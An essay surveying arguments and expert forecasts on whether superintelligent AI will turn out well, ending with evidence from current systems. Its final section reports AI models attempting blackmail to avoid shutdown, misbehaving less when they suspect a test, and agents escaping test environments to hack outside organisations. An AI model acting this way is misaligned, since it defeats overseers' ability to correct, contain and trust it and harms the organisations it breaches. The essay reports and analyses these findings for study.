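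The claim that society adopts AI slowly has therefore held up much better than the claim that self-improvement is remote. But slow adoption gives the least protection inside AI companies, where self-improvement would begin. These companies need no regulator's approval to use AI in their own research, and Udinmwen reports that some researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents. Shortages of computing power may still slow them, but the rules that delay adoption elsewhere, such as hospital procurement rules, won't. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2025 that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, and that if they were wrong, they would probably be completely wrong. Anyone who still expects a good outcome needs reasons that would hold even if superintelligence arrived early.

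### What language models learn from people

One such reason is that language models learn from human writing before anyone trains them to pursue goals. To predict the next line of a story about a broken promise, a model needs some grasp of promises, disappointment and shame. Later training can build on concepts the model already has, such as what a reasonable supervisor would want. MIRI's evolution analogy lacks this step, because our ancestors had no concept of reproductive success that natural selection could tie their desires to.

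Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in "AI Is Easy to Control" (2023) that developers have powers over an AI that no parent or government has over a person. Developers can read and change any number inside the system, and they can run thousands of tests on the same system. The two estimated the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%.

Alignment specialists tend to be more guarded, even when they are hopeful. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that alignment was not solved but increasingly looked solvable. He has long favoured building an AI about as good at alignment research as people are, checking it carefully, and then having it help align its successors. The unsolved part is how to supervise systems whose work people can no longer judge for themselves. His colleague Evan Hubinger wrote in November 2025 that most current models were pretty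 well aligned, but that alignment remained a hard, unsolved problem. He worried about supervision, and also that training systems by trial and error on long real-world tasks could reward them for seeking power. Both men work for a company that stands to profit if alignment succeeds, though both acknowledge that problems remain.

The obvious reply is that a system can understand a norm without caring about it, as con artists do with honesty. Learning from human writing makes it easier for developers to specify what they want, but it also teaches a model how people deceive each other and what a trustworthy answer looks like.

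Training has also become less favourable to safety. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who later joined Anthropic, thought the shortest path to powerful AI looked fairly safe because models learned mostly by predicting text, with only a little reinforcement learning, but he expected this to get worse. Todd lists reinforcement learning as one of the four main drivers of recent progress. When developers reward only the final result of a long task, they may not notice if the model reached it in a way they would have rejected. The good behaviour of models in 2023 is therefore limited evidence about how their successors will behave.

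A further objection is that superintelligence could be dangerous even if alignment works. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that the basic danger is the power superintelligence confers, whether it acts for itself or obeys someone else. He mentions Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that in the 1980s and 1990s sought weapons to kill nearly everyone. An obedient superintelligence could help such a group find what Nielsen calls a recipe for ruin, a simple and inexpensive way to cause a global catastrophe. Developers could train systems to refuse these requests, but safety would then depend on every widely available system refusing, or on defences that work when one does not.

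### Living alongside misaligned AI

Another argument for optimism is that even if alignment fails, parties with conflicting aims seldom destroy one another. Sometimes they benefit each other. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves roam near their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves catch rodents more easily near the monkeys. People could probably exterminate bees, but protect them because they pollinate crops.

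Sometimes the parties keep apart. Swimmers avoid jellyfish, and rival criminal gangs often look for new markets because a fight to the finish would do them more harm than good. Most often the stronger party ignores the weaker one, as people ignore plankton. A misaligned AI might likewise trade with people, avoid them or ignore them while it pursued its own interests.

On this view, superhuman ability does not make disaster more likely relative to the peaceful outcomes. A superhuman AI could destroy people more easily, but it could also more easily find energy elsewhere or find some use for people. We therefore cannot tell from its ability alone which of these it would choose.

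However, an AI that becomes better at taking what people have may not become equally able to do without it. Suppose an AI wants some land that people occupy, and the land is worth 3 units to it. Taking the land would lose it 10 units through effort and retaliation, so it leaves the people alone. If its abilities then improve until the loss is only 1, and the land is still worth 3, it takes the land. Fear of retaliation is one of the main reasons strong parties leave weaker ones in peace, and a superintelligence would have less to fear than any party in the historical examples.

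Counting peaceful relationships is also misleading, because most plankton live where nobody wants to build anything. The orangutans in MIRI's example are a closer comparison, since people wanted their forests. The historical cases show that conflicting aims needn't lead to war, which is a good reason to doubt that extinction is certain. They are much weaker evidence about what happens when one side wants the other's resources and faces little resistance.

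Some peaceful outcomes would still be bad. Supporters of the argument suggest that AI might domesticate people, and compare such people to Bengal cats, which no longer have to hunt for food. They might be comfortable, but like Minsky's pets they would have lost their independence. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that people will go extinct than to expect a good future.

### Modest competence and some luck

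Karnofsky made a more limited claim in 2023, that humanity had a better than 10% chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the effort to prevent it stopped growing and produced no surprising discoveries. He called this "success without dignity", in answer to Yudkowsky, who had suggested that humanity could at best hope to die with dignity.

The first task is to build AI of roughly human ability that does not turn on its makers. Karnofsky thinks danger is likely without special precautions, but he isn't certain. A lot depends on whether raters can reward good behaviour accurately, and on whether a model learns to do what they intended or just whatever earns a reward. It also matters whether training checks each step of a task or only the result, and whether capable minds naturally develop ambitious goals. Nobody knows the answers, and some might be favourable.

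Developers could improve the odds without a major breakthrough. They could train AIs to make the best case that another AI is dangerous, while people check a random sample of the arguments in depth. They could search for situations in which a model misbehaves and train it to behave better in them. They might also train models on their own internal states to discourage dishonesty. That training could instead teach a model to disguise those states, but an AI with only human-level ability may be unable to do so. Companies would have commercial reasons to do some of this work anyway, such as avoiding lawsuits.

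The second task is to stop anyone else from releasing a dangerous system, and to keep AI aligned as it passes human level. By then, trustworthy AIs might greatly outnumber the others and could work on safety. Karnofsky thinks any of several developments might be enough. Researchers could find an alignment method that takes few resources and keeps working as systems improve. A frightening demonstration could persuade governments to impose strict standards and monitoring. Or AI could become so good at repairing security flaws that people could contain even very capable systems. If one of these happened early, safety research would not have to keep up with capabilities for long.

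He expects the effort to look messy up close, with imperfect tests, rules that companies find ways around, and reckless people even in the best laboratories. But he thinks most successful human projects look like that, including the eradication of smallpox. Flawed safeguards don't necessarily lead to a bad outcome.

Karnofsky considers three main objections. AI might advance past human level before people can make use of safe human-level systems. It might be impossible to build even human-level AI without giving it dangerous ambitions. And a few misaligned systems might do irreparable harm however many good ones opposed them. He thinks each objection is less than 50% likely to be right, but any one of them could ruin the plan. If each had a 40% chance of being right, and they were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be only about 22%. That chance would be higher if the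 objections tend to be right or wrong together, which seems plausible. The argument therefore counts against near-certain doom but doesn't show that success is likely. It also concerns only AI takeover, so even if the plan succeeded completely, a few people might still use obedient AI to seize power.

Time is the weakest part of the plan. Karnofsky accepted that only months might separate human-level AI from far more capable systems, but hoped that large numbers of AIs could get a lot done in those months. He said he had relied heavily on conversations with Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who spoke at the Berkeley workshop. In November 2026, Christiano warned on a podcast that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year, according to *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If they arrive before developers have tested the watchdogs and other precautions, a good outcome will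 depend much more on the luck Karnofsky had in mind.

### Expected gains and the cost of waiting

Many optimists who expect superintelligence also think going without it would be terrible. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten. He imagined an end to most infectious diseases and cancers, doubled lifespans, and very fast growth in poor countries. If machines also produced most goods and services cheaply, people could spend much less of their lives working.

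About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, each year of delay would mean tens of millions of preventable deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this argument in "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" (2026) and compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average. If they stopped aging and kept the death rate of a healthy young adult, they would live about 1,400 more years on average. Someone who cared only about their expected years of life should prefer building superintelligence to never having it, even at a 97% risk of immediate death, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, which is more than 40.

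However, few people who want to slow down propose waiting forever. During a one-year delay, around 0.75% of the roughly eight billion people alive would die and lose the chance of a much longer life. If superintelligence has a 70% chance of going well, the delay would be worth it for people alive today as long as it raised that chance by slightly more than half a percentage point. Bostrom concludes that under many assumptions the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. The deaths during a pause are a strong objection if the pause is long and achieves nothing, but a weak one if it is short and makes the system noticeably safer.

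Delaying superintelligence may also do less harm than it seems, because superintelligence would not bring cures immediately. Kapoor and colleagues note that clinical trials take years, partly for good safety reasons, so discovering drugs faster would only leave more of them waiting for trials. They want researchers to ask whether trials could become quicker, perhaps by testing more drugs in computer simulations. Reforms like that could start saving lives before anyone builds superintelligence, and they would not put humanity at risk.

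The calculation changes if future generations count. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom estimated that, for a utilitarian who values all the lives the universe could support, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. His later paper deliberately considers only people who already exist. Even for them, the comparison with surgery leaves out consent. A dying 80-year-old might reasonably accept a 30% risk of death for a chance at centuries more life, but a healthy 20-year-old might not, and a company that builds superintelligence makes the choice for both.

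## What the probability estimates are worth

Anyone weighing a year's delay against the lives that would be lost in that year needs a probability that superintelligence will go well. The probabilities people quote often come from surveys of experts. Published estimates of the chance of disaster range from practically zero to 99%. Much of that range is real disagreement, but some arises because the experts answered different questions.

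### Who answered, and what they said

Some of the most pessimistic estimates come from people who work on the danger. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of that field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who let them publish their answers, the median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the range was 5% to 95%. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so disagreement about dates accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

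Researchers who build AI without specialising in its dangers tend to give lower figures. In autumn 2023 AI Impacts, a research group with an interest in existential risk, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One question came unusually close to asking how good the future will be. It asked respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for example, extinction). DailyAI reports that 68.3% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But 48% of this group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 59% of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave an extremely good one at least 5%.

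The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5%, as it had been in 2016 and 2022. Other medians in 2016 included 20% for an extremely good outcome, 25% for a good one and 10% for a bad one. Although the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2022, 48% of respondents that year gave it at least a 10% chance, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Traders in *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, a prediction market on Manifold, have put a 69% chance on the median rising above 5% in the next wave of the survey.

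In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues deliberately avoided asking for probabilities. In June and July 2024, the University College London team emailed almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers and got 4,260 usable responses. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 who answered it, 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, and misinformation and jobs were also named much more often than existential risk. On a separate question about the overall balance, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or equalled its risks.

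This 3.4% is a share of people, not a chance of extinction like AI Impacts' 5%, so the two figures shouldn't be compared directly. A researcher who thinks extinction has a 10% chance, but who sees misinformation every day, might well write "misinformation". Karanam, who sorted most of the answers by hand, cautions in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* against relying on the figure alone, since a slightly larger group worried about aligning or controlling advanced AI.

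The ranking also depends on how the team grouped the answers. Alignment and control had 4.0%, concentration of power 3.9% and disempowerment 1.0%. Together with existential risk, these total 12.3%, which would exceed malicious use. The true combined share may be smaller, because one answer could fall into up to three categories, and some people who wrote about concentrated power meant today's technology companies. Still, the answers are good evidence that few researchers put extinction first, but much weaker evidence that few worry about losing control.

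In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked another large group, 272 experts, to assess 24 risks. They used a Delphi study, in which experts usually see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the experts gave a 12% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to a catastrophe by 2030 if people tried to reduce the risk, and more than 20% if they didn't. The study defined a catastrophe as over a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, which is far milder than extinction. Damage of $100 billion is about a thousandth of the world's yearly output, and one very bad software failure could cause it.

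### Selection and wording

Most people who receive these surveys don't answer. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly 14% took part. The London team's response rate was 7.6%. If a fifth of all AI researchers are very worried and are twice as likely as their colleagues to reply, they will make up a third of the respondents. Worried researchers could also be underrepresented if they are busier. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that she ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers. She suspects that the people who answer are often more junior, or keen to be heard.

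The summit's organisers deliberately invited people who already thought existential risk was worth devoting their careers to. Anyone who had looked into the subject and found the risk overblown was probably not there. The summit's median of 25% is a fair summary of what one professional community believes, but not of what experts in general believe.

The wording of the questions matters too. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions were written from the pessimists' point of view. For some of them, respondents had to assume that machines would surpass people at everything, which he doesn't regard as a given. Tim van Erven did take part and regretted it, because the questions never specified how extinction would happen. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts' research,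 replied that at least one survey should measure whether researchers consider extinction a serious risk.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* offers a better defence. The survey had four versions of its question about outcomes like extinction, and everyone who completed it answered two of them. The median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the other, so the finding doesn't depend on a single wording. However, the 10% version was about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, while one of the 5% versions was about extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way, which includes loss of control. The narrower event cannot be more probable than the broader one. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but a few extra words seem to have doubled the median.

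The same researchers' predictions about dates shifted even more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites their median estimate of a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about being able to automate every occupation, the date was 2116. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year gap must come from how people picture the two questions. With numbers this sensitive, we can still tell whether a group is thinking of 5% or 50%, but hardly whether it is thinking of 5% or 10%.

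### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, investigated the beliefs underlying estimates of P(doom), slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 replied. Their opinions formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off, and that others exaggerate the danger. The other group saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

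The respondents least worried about catastrophe also knew least about the arguments for it. About 63% of the whole sample had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or knew only the name. This is the idea, central to MIRI's case, that an AI with almost any goal would resist being switched off and try to gain resources. Field concludes that better explanations might change sceptics' minds. That could be true, but people who already find AI frightening are also more likely to read the arguments that it is dangerous. Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from a single fellowship programme, to which Field also belonged. The safety researchers knew less than other respondents about some standard machine-learning methods.

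Even so, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Someone can think that others overstate a danger and still want specialists working on it. Opinions about policy are a similarly poor guide to probabilities. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Among Americans, 64% think AI is developing too fast (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). A researcher who puts the risk at 3% may find that intolerable and want to stop, while one who puts it at 20% may want to continue because they think a pause would give the lead to somebody worse.

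In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of the national security experts surveyed said that the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. For many decisions, that comparison is more useful than another percentage. People who would refuse a 1% risk of extinction don't need to know whether the real figure is 5% or 25% before they object.

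### Extinction, disempowerment and missing dates

One question at the summit covered both extinction and permanent disempowerment, and respondents understood disempowerment in different ways. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and said this might not make the future bad. Another counted a future as disempowerment only if it preserved few or none of our values. A third asked how much control most people have over their own time even now. The question also didn't mention AI, and one respondent was thinking mainly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Two people who answered 25% may therefore have expected very different futures.

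The probability of an AI takeover can be much higher than the probability of extinction from one. Someone who gives takeover a 35% chance, and thinks it would lead to extinction one time in four, puts the risk of extinction from takeover at about 9%. A newspaper could truthfully report either number as that person's estimate of the risk from AI. The 35% is more relevant to whether people keep a real say in their future, but even that leaves out the risk of a dictatorship run by humans.

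Individual researchers' estimates have similar problems. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collects several. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thinks the chance of extinction within the next decade is above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, has put the risk of extinction at about 50%, without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

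Assuming a constant annual risk, Irving's 50% would mean about 7% a year if it applied to the next decade, but only 0.7% if it applied to the next century. Williams's estimate has a date and a condition. A person who agreed with it and saw an even chance of a slowdown that removed the danger would put the overall risk at 35%. Hubinger and Nanda gave only lower limits. These are serious warnings from people who know the technology well, but nobody can average them.

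### What good forecasters add

A forecasting tournament that included people with a record of accurate predictions produced widely different estimates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, brought together 169 experts and superforecasters to assess the risks facing humanity. The participants debated one another and could win money for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. Afterward, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Excluding a few answers of exactly zero, nine in ten of the estimates were between about one in a million and 37%.

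By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's short-term questions. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, so their records give no reason to prefer one group's view of extinction. But both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters underestimated it more. If the 0.38% figure was so low partly because superforecasters expected slow progress, we should be somewhat less confident in it.

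In 2023, before those scores were in, the institute chose 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and had them work together to find out why. The worried participants, all experts, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need to see evidence that is about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Three independent events would be enough if each were six times as likely if a catastrophe is coming. The group therefore looked for the questions that would change people's minds the most and whose answers would be known by 2030. This is a sensible use of forecasting because it gives both sides a way to discover that they were wrong.

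More recent work by the Forecasting Research Institute shows how much experts' estimates depend on the speed of AI progress. In May and June 2026, the institute asked LEAP, its panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

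If, for simplicity, we treat these as the only two possibilities, someone who thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance should put the risk at 3.6%. If they raise that chance to 60% because of METR's findings, the risk rises to 6.8%, although they have learned nothing new about alignment. In the spring the panel's experts still expected AGI around 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Lifland and colleagues expect something similar decades earlier. Anyone who trusts the experts' judgement of the danger but thinks their dates are too late should therefore use a number closer to 10% than to 2%.

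Probability estimates are also easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* says that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that a scenario of rapid progress had come closest to the truth. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. This was a mistake because a forecaster who is certain that 23% of panellists will choose that scenario gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that all of them will and otherwise none will. The institute corrected its report after readers objected.

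### Few questions about dignity or agency

Nearly all of these questions concern death, damage or a general balance of good and bad. A researcher could call the country run by courteous machines "on balance good", or even "extremely good", because its citizens are healthy and rich. AI Impacts' five outcomes don't specify whether people would still govern themselves. A seizure of power would not count as a catastrophe in the LEAP question if nobody died.

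A few surveys come closer. In 2022 the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked 540 technology specialists whether, by 2035, designers would let people easily control most decisions made with the help of machines, and 56% said no. The question was about everyday technology more than superintelligence, and the specialists were not a random sample. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that 58.3% of the LEAP experts expect AI to make Americans better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years, compared with 36.9% of the public. Of the experts, 68.4% expect it to make Americans worse at forming meaningful relationships. But people could get better at making decisions while losing the power to affect what happens, for example if they chose wisely between two candidates who could no longer change anything.

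The median LEAP expert saw roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes a later round, in which the panel considered benefits such as an extra ten years of life expectancy. The two sets of answers are compatible, since people could live much longer under governments they cannot remove. To derive the chance of a good future from any of these surveys, a reader has to identify the conditions it leaves out and estimate their probabilities with little help.

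### A worked chain of conditions

Someone can think each danger will probably be avoided and still expect a bad future. Suppose a good future requires that AI systems don't seize control, that no small group uses AI to gain lasting power over everyone else, and that institutions stay accountable to people they no longer need. If the first has a probability of 0.75, the second 0.6 given the first, and the third 0.6 given the first two, the chance of a good future is 0.75 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 27%. These figures are illustrations, like MacAskill's for surviving and flourishing.

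The 27% depends heavily on the three probabilities multiplied to get it. If each were 0.1 lower, the result would be 16%, and if each were 0.1 higher, it would be 42%. Taking the 0.75 directly from the summit's median of 25% for disaster would also be a mistake. Some respondents probably included permanent dictatorships in their estimates, so multiplying by 0.6 for concentration of power would count that danger twice.

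Adding stages lowers the result, sometimes for good reasons. If people also need a secure income to have real independence, and that has a 0.8 chance given everything else, the total falls to 22%. But suppose the forecaster only splits "institutions go on answering to people" into "elections continue" and "officials obey the results". The chance of both should still be 0.6, or about 0.77 each if they are equally likely. A forecaster who gives each of them 0.6 out of habit gets a total of 16%, even though the split added no new requirement.

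Links between the stages can matter even more, as they did with the steps towards extinction. Suppose the world is equally likely to be competent or careless. The chances of meeting the three conditions are 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9 in a competent world, and 0.55, 0.3 and 0.3 in a careless one. The averages are still 0.75, 0.6 and 0.6, but the chance of a good future is now 41%. Someone who reasoned correctly from stage to stage would reach the same figure. If they learned that AI had not taken over, they would think the world was probably competent and raise the second number to 0.68. If the second condition was also met, they would raise the third to 0.80.

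Links between the conditions can also lower the result, since some remedies for one danger make another worse. Suppose governments either put all advanced AI under one tightly guarded authority or leave it dispersed, again with even odds. Under the authority, the chance of avoiding an AI takeover is 0.95, but the chance of avoiding a human takeover is only 0.3. With dispersed AI, the chances are 0.55 and 0.9. If the third condition has a 0.6 chance in both cases, the chance of a good future is 23%.

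The chain also treats each failure as final. If one in five of the regimes that seized power later gave way to free government, the second number would rise from 0.6 to 0.68, and the original 27% would become 31%. An automated army would make such a recovery less likely.

If we know only that the three conditions have separate chances of 75%, 60% and 60%, the chance of meeting all three could be anything from zero to 60%. Asking experts about each condition separately would therefore not establish the combined chance, however many replied. Researchers would have to ask the same people about each condition in turn, assuming the earlier ones had been met.

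## What present AI systems and institutions show

Any numerical estimate for those three conditions depends on assumptions about how AI and institutions behave. Nobody can observe a superintelligence, but there is already evidence on three questions on which the positions disagree: whether AI stays aligned as it becomes more capable, whether people keep their leverage, and whether there is time to correct mistakes.

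### Whether alignment holds as models become more capable

Optimists and pessimists both expect today's models to behave well most of the time. Belrose and Pope would attribute this to training, while MIRI would say that a misaligned model would also behave well in any test it could recognise. The optimists' view implies that misbehaviour should become rarer with each generation, in real use as well as in tests, whereas MIRI's implies that models should increasingly behave well in tests and less well elsewhere as they get better at telling the difference.

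In "Agentic Misalignment" (2025), Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and colleagues put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so these figures don't measure how often models would blackmail anyone in practice, but they do show that training at the time had not ruled out such behaviour.

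Another result from the same study makes all tests of this kind harder to interpret. The researchers had Claude consider whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it decided the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it decided it was being tested.

Training can greatly reduce AI models' bad behaviour in tests. In "Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training" (2025), Bronson Schoen, Evgenia Nitishinskaya and colleagues, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, trained two models to reason about written rules before acting. The rules forbade covert actions, such as lying about a task or secretly doing it badly. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions by one model, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%. The improvement carried over to new situations, which is good evidence for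 the optimists. But the trained models also wrote more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the cases it treats as real use and 0.1% of the cases it treats as tests. If it identifies half of all tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of about 5%. If a later version identifies 95% of them, the measured rate will be about 0.6%. That is more than an eightfold drop, even though the model still misbehaves in 10% of the cases it treats as real use.

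Researchers can partly get round this by looking inside the model. For "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit the known flaws of automated raters, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine its internal workings and training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to it failed. This supports Belrose and Pope's point that developers have powers over an AI that nobody has over a person. However, the teams knew there was something to find, and the model was not clever enough to resist much.

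In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems. An OpenAI agent escaped from the closed environment of a security test, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models (Cameron, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, 2026). By the end of July, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations (Mousicos, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*, 2026). A week later, Meta said that one of its models had gone online on its own and hacked another company (ABC News, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, 2026). That model had exploited a security flaw during an evaluation (Maundrill, *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*, 2026).

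These are the five cases the three companies had disclosed by September, according to *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026). Cross also cites a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Agents in the study took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. At the end of September, *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (YAC News, 2026) reported that Australia was investigating an OpenAI agent that had read private files on an internal government server and written new ones to it.

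An agent could do all this without wanting to take over. While trying to complete a hacking exercise, it may treat the limits of the test as one more obstacle, much as Stockfish finds a new plan when its opponent blocks the old one. The incidents are therefore better evidence for MIRI's claim that capable agents push past limits than for its claim that their aims will leave no room for people. Agents in security tests are also more likely to hack something than agents doing accounting. But one developer's carelessness can't explain intrusions by agents from three companies, all of which train their models to behave well. The companies found and disclosed these cases, but nobody knows how many others they missed.

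Defences have improved as well. The UK government reported that its institute's testers needed minutes to find a general way round one model's safety rules, but several hours for a later generation, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system they tested was still vulnerable. These tests measure how well a model resists people who want to misuse it, not how it behaves when left alone.

To address the second problem, developers rely heavily on reading the reasoning models write as they work. In METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also found that the model had cheated many times. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, as its researchers had warned in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann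 and colleagues).

Optimism would be more justified if misbehaviour in a random sample of real work kept falling from one generation of models to the next while agents did longer tasks with less supervision. Real work is a better measure than tests because it gives a model fewer signs that the situation is staged. Optimism would also be more justified if auditors kept finding planted flaws in much more capable models, including models trained to hide them. The case for pessimism would be much stronger if a model that had passed every audit turned out to have pursued an aim of its own over many separate tasks, or if an agent broke into a system and then deliberately hid this from its developer.

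### Whether people keep their leverage

The theory of gradual disempowerment predicts that people will lose influence as institutions stop needing their work, although wages may rise at first. Narayanan and Kapoor expect jobs to change slowly enough for workers and laws to adapt. Both views are compatible with several good years for workers, so the present figures show the current trend but can't establish which view is right.

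Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026). Gross domestic income is everything that workers, owners and the state receive from a country's production. If the rest of the year was similar, 2026 will be the first year in many decades in which employees received less than half.

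We would expect labour's share of income to fall early in a process of disempowerment, but AI has had little time to cause the fall seen so far. The share was around 58% in 1970, and most of the decline came before ChatGPT existed. Economists have blamed global trade, weaker unions and the growth of very profitable companies, among other things. AI may have contributed recently without replacing anyone, since building data centres has brought chip makers enormous profits, and higher profits reduce labour's share.

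Pay can rise even as the labour share falls. If an economy of $100 pays its workers $51, then grows to $110 and pays them 49.6%, they receive about $54.60, or 7% more than before. They are better off but have a smaller part of the whole, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Income is also an imperfect measure of leverage. Dockworkers earn a tiny share of any country's income, yet a strike can close its ports. The labour share would be much stronger evidence if it fell by two points a year for several years, and fell fastest in the industries that used AI the most.

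Young people may feel AI's effects on jobs first, because employers can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but with no discernible fall in the total number employed. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026) reports that hiring of young people in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

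Studies like these can detect a difference between exposed occupations and others, but they can't easily show that AI caused it. Exposed jobs include a lot of programming and office work, and employers in those fields may have cut back for other reasons, such as higher interest rates or too much hiring during the pandemic. The Canadian result suggests that something besides AI is having an effect there. The French result is less reassuring than it looks, since a firm that stops recruiting can keep most of its staff for years. AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start a career, but there is little sign so far that employers can do without people in general.

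People can also give up leverage voluntarily, by letting AI decide for them. In "Who's in Charge?" (2026), a study for Anthropic, Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud used an AI classifier to search about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In a typical example of distorted action, a user asks what to say to a partner and sends Claude's words unchanged.

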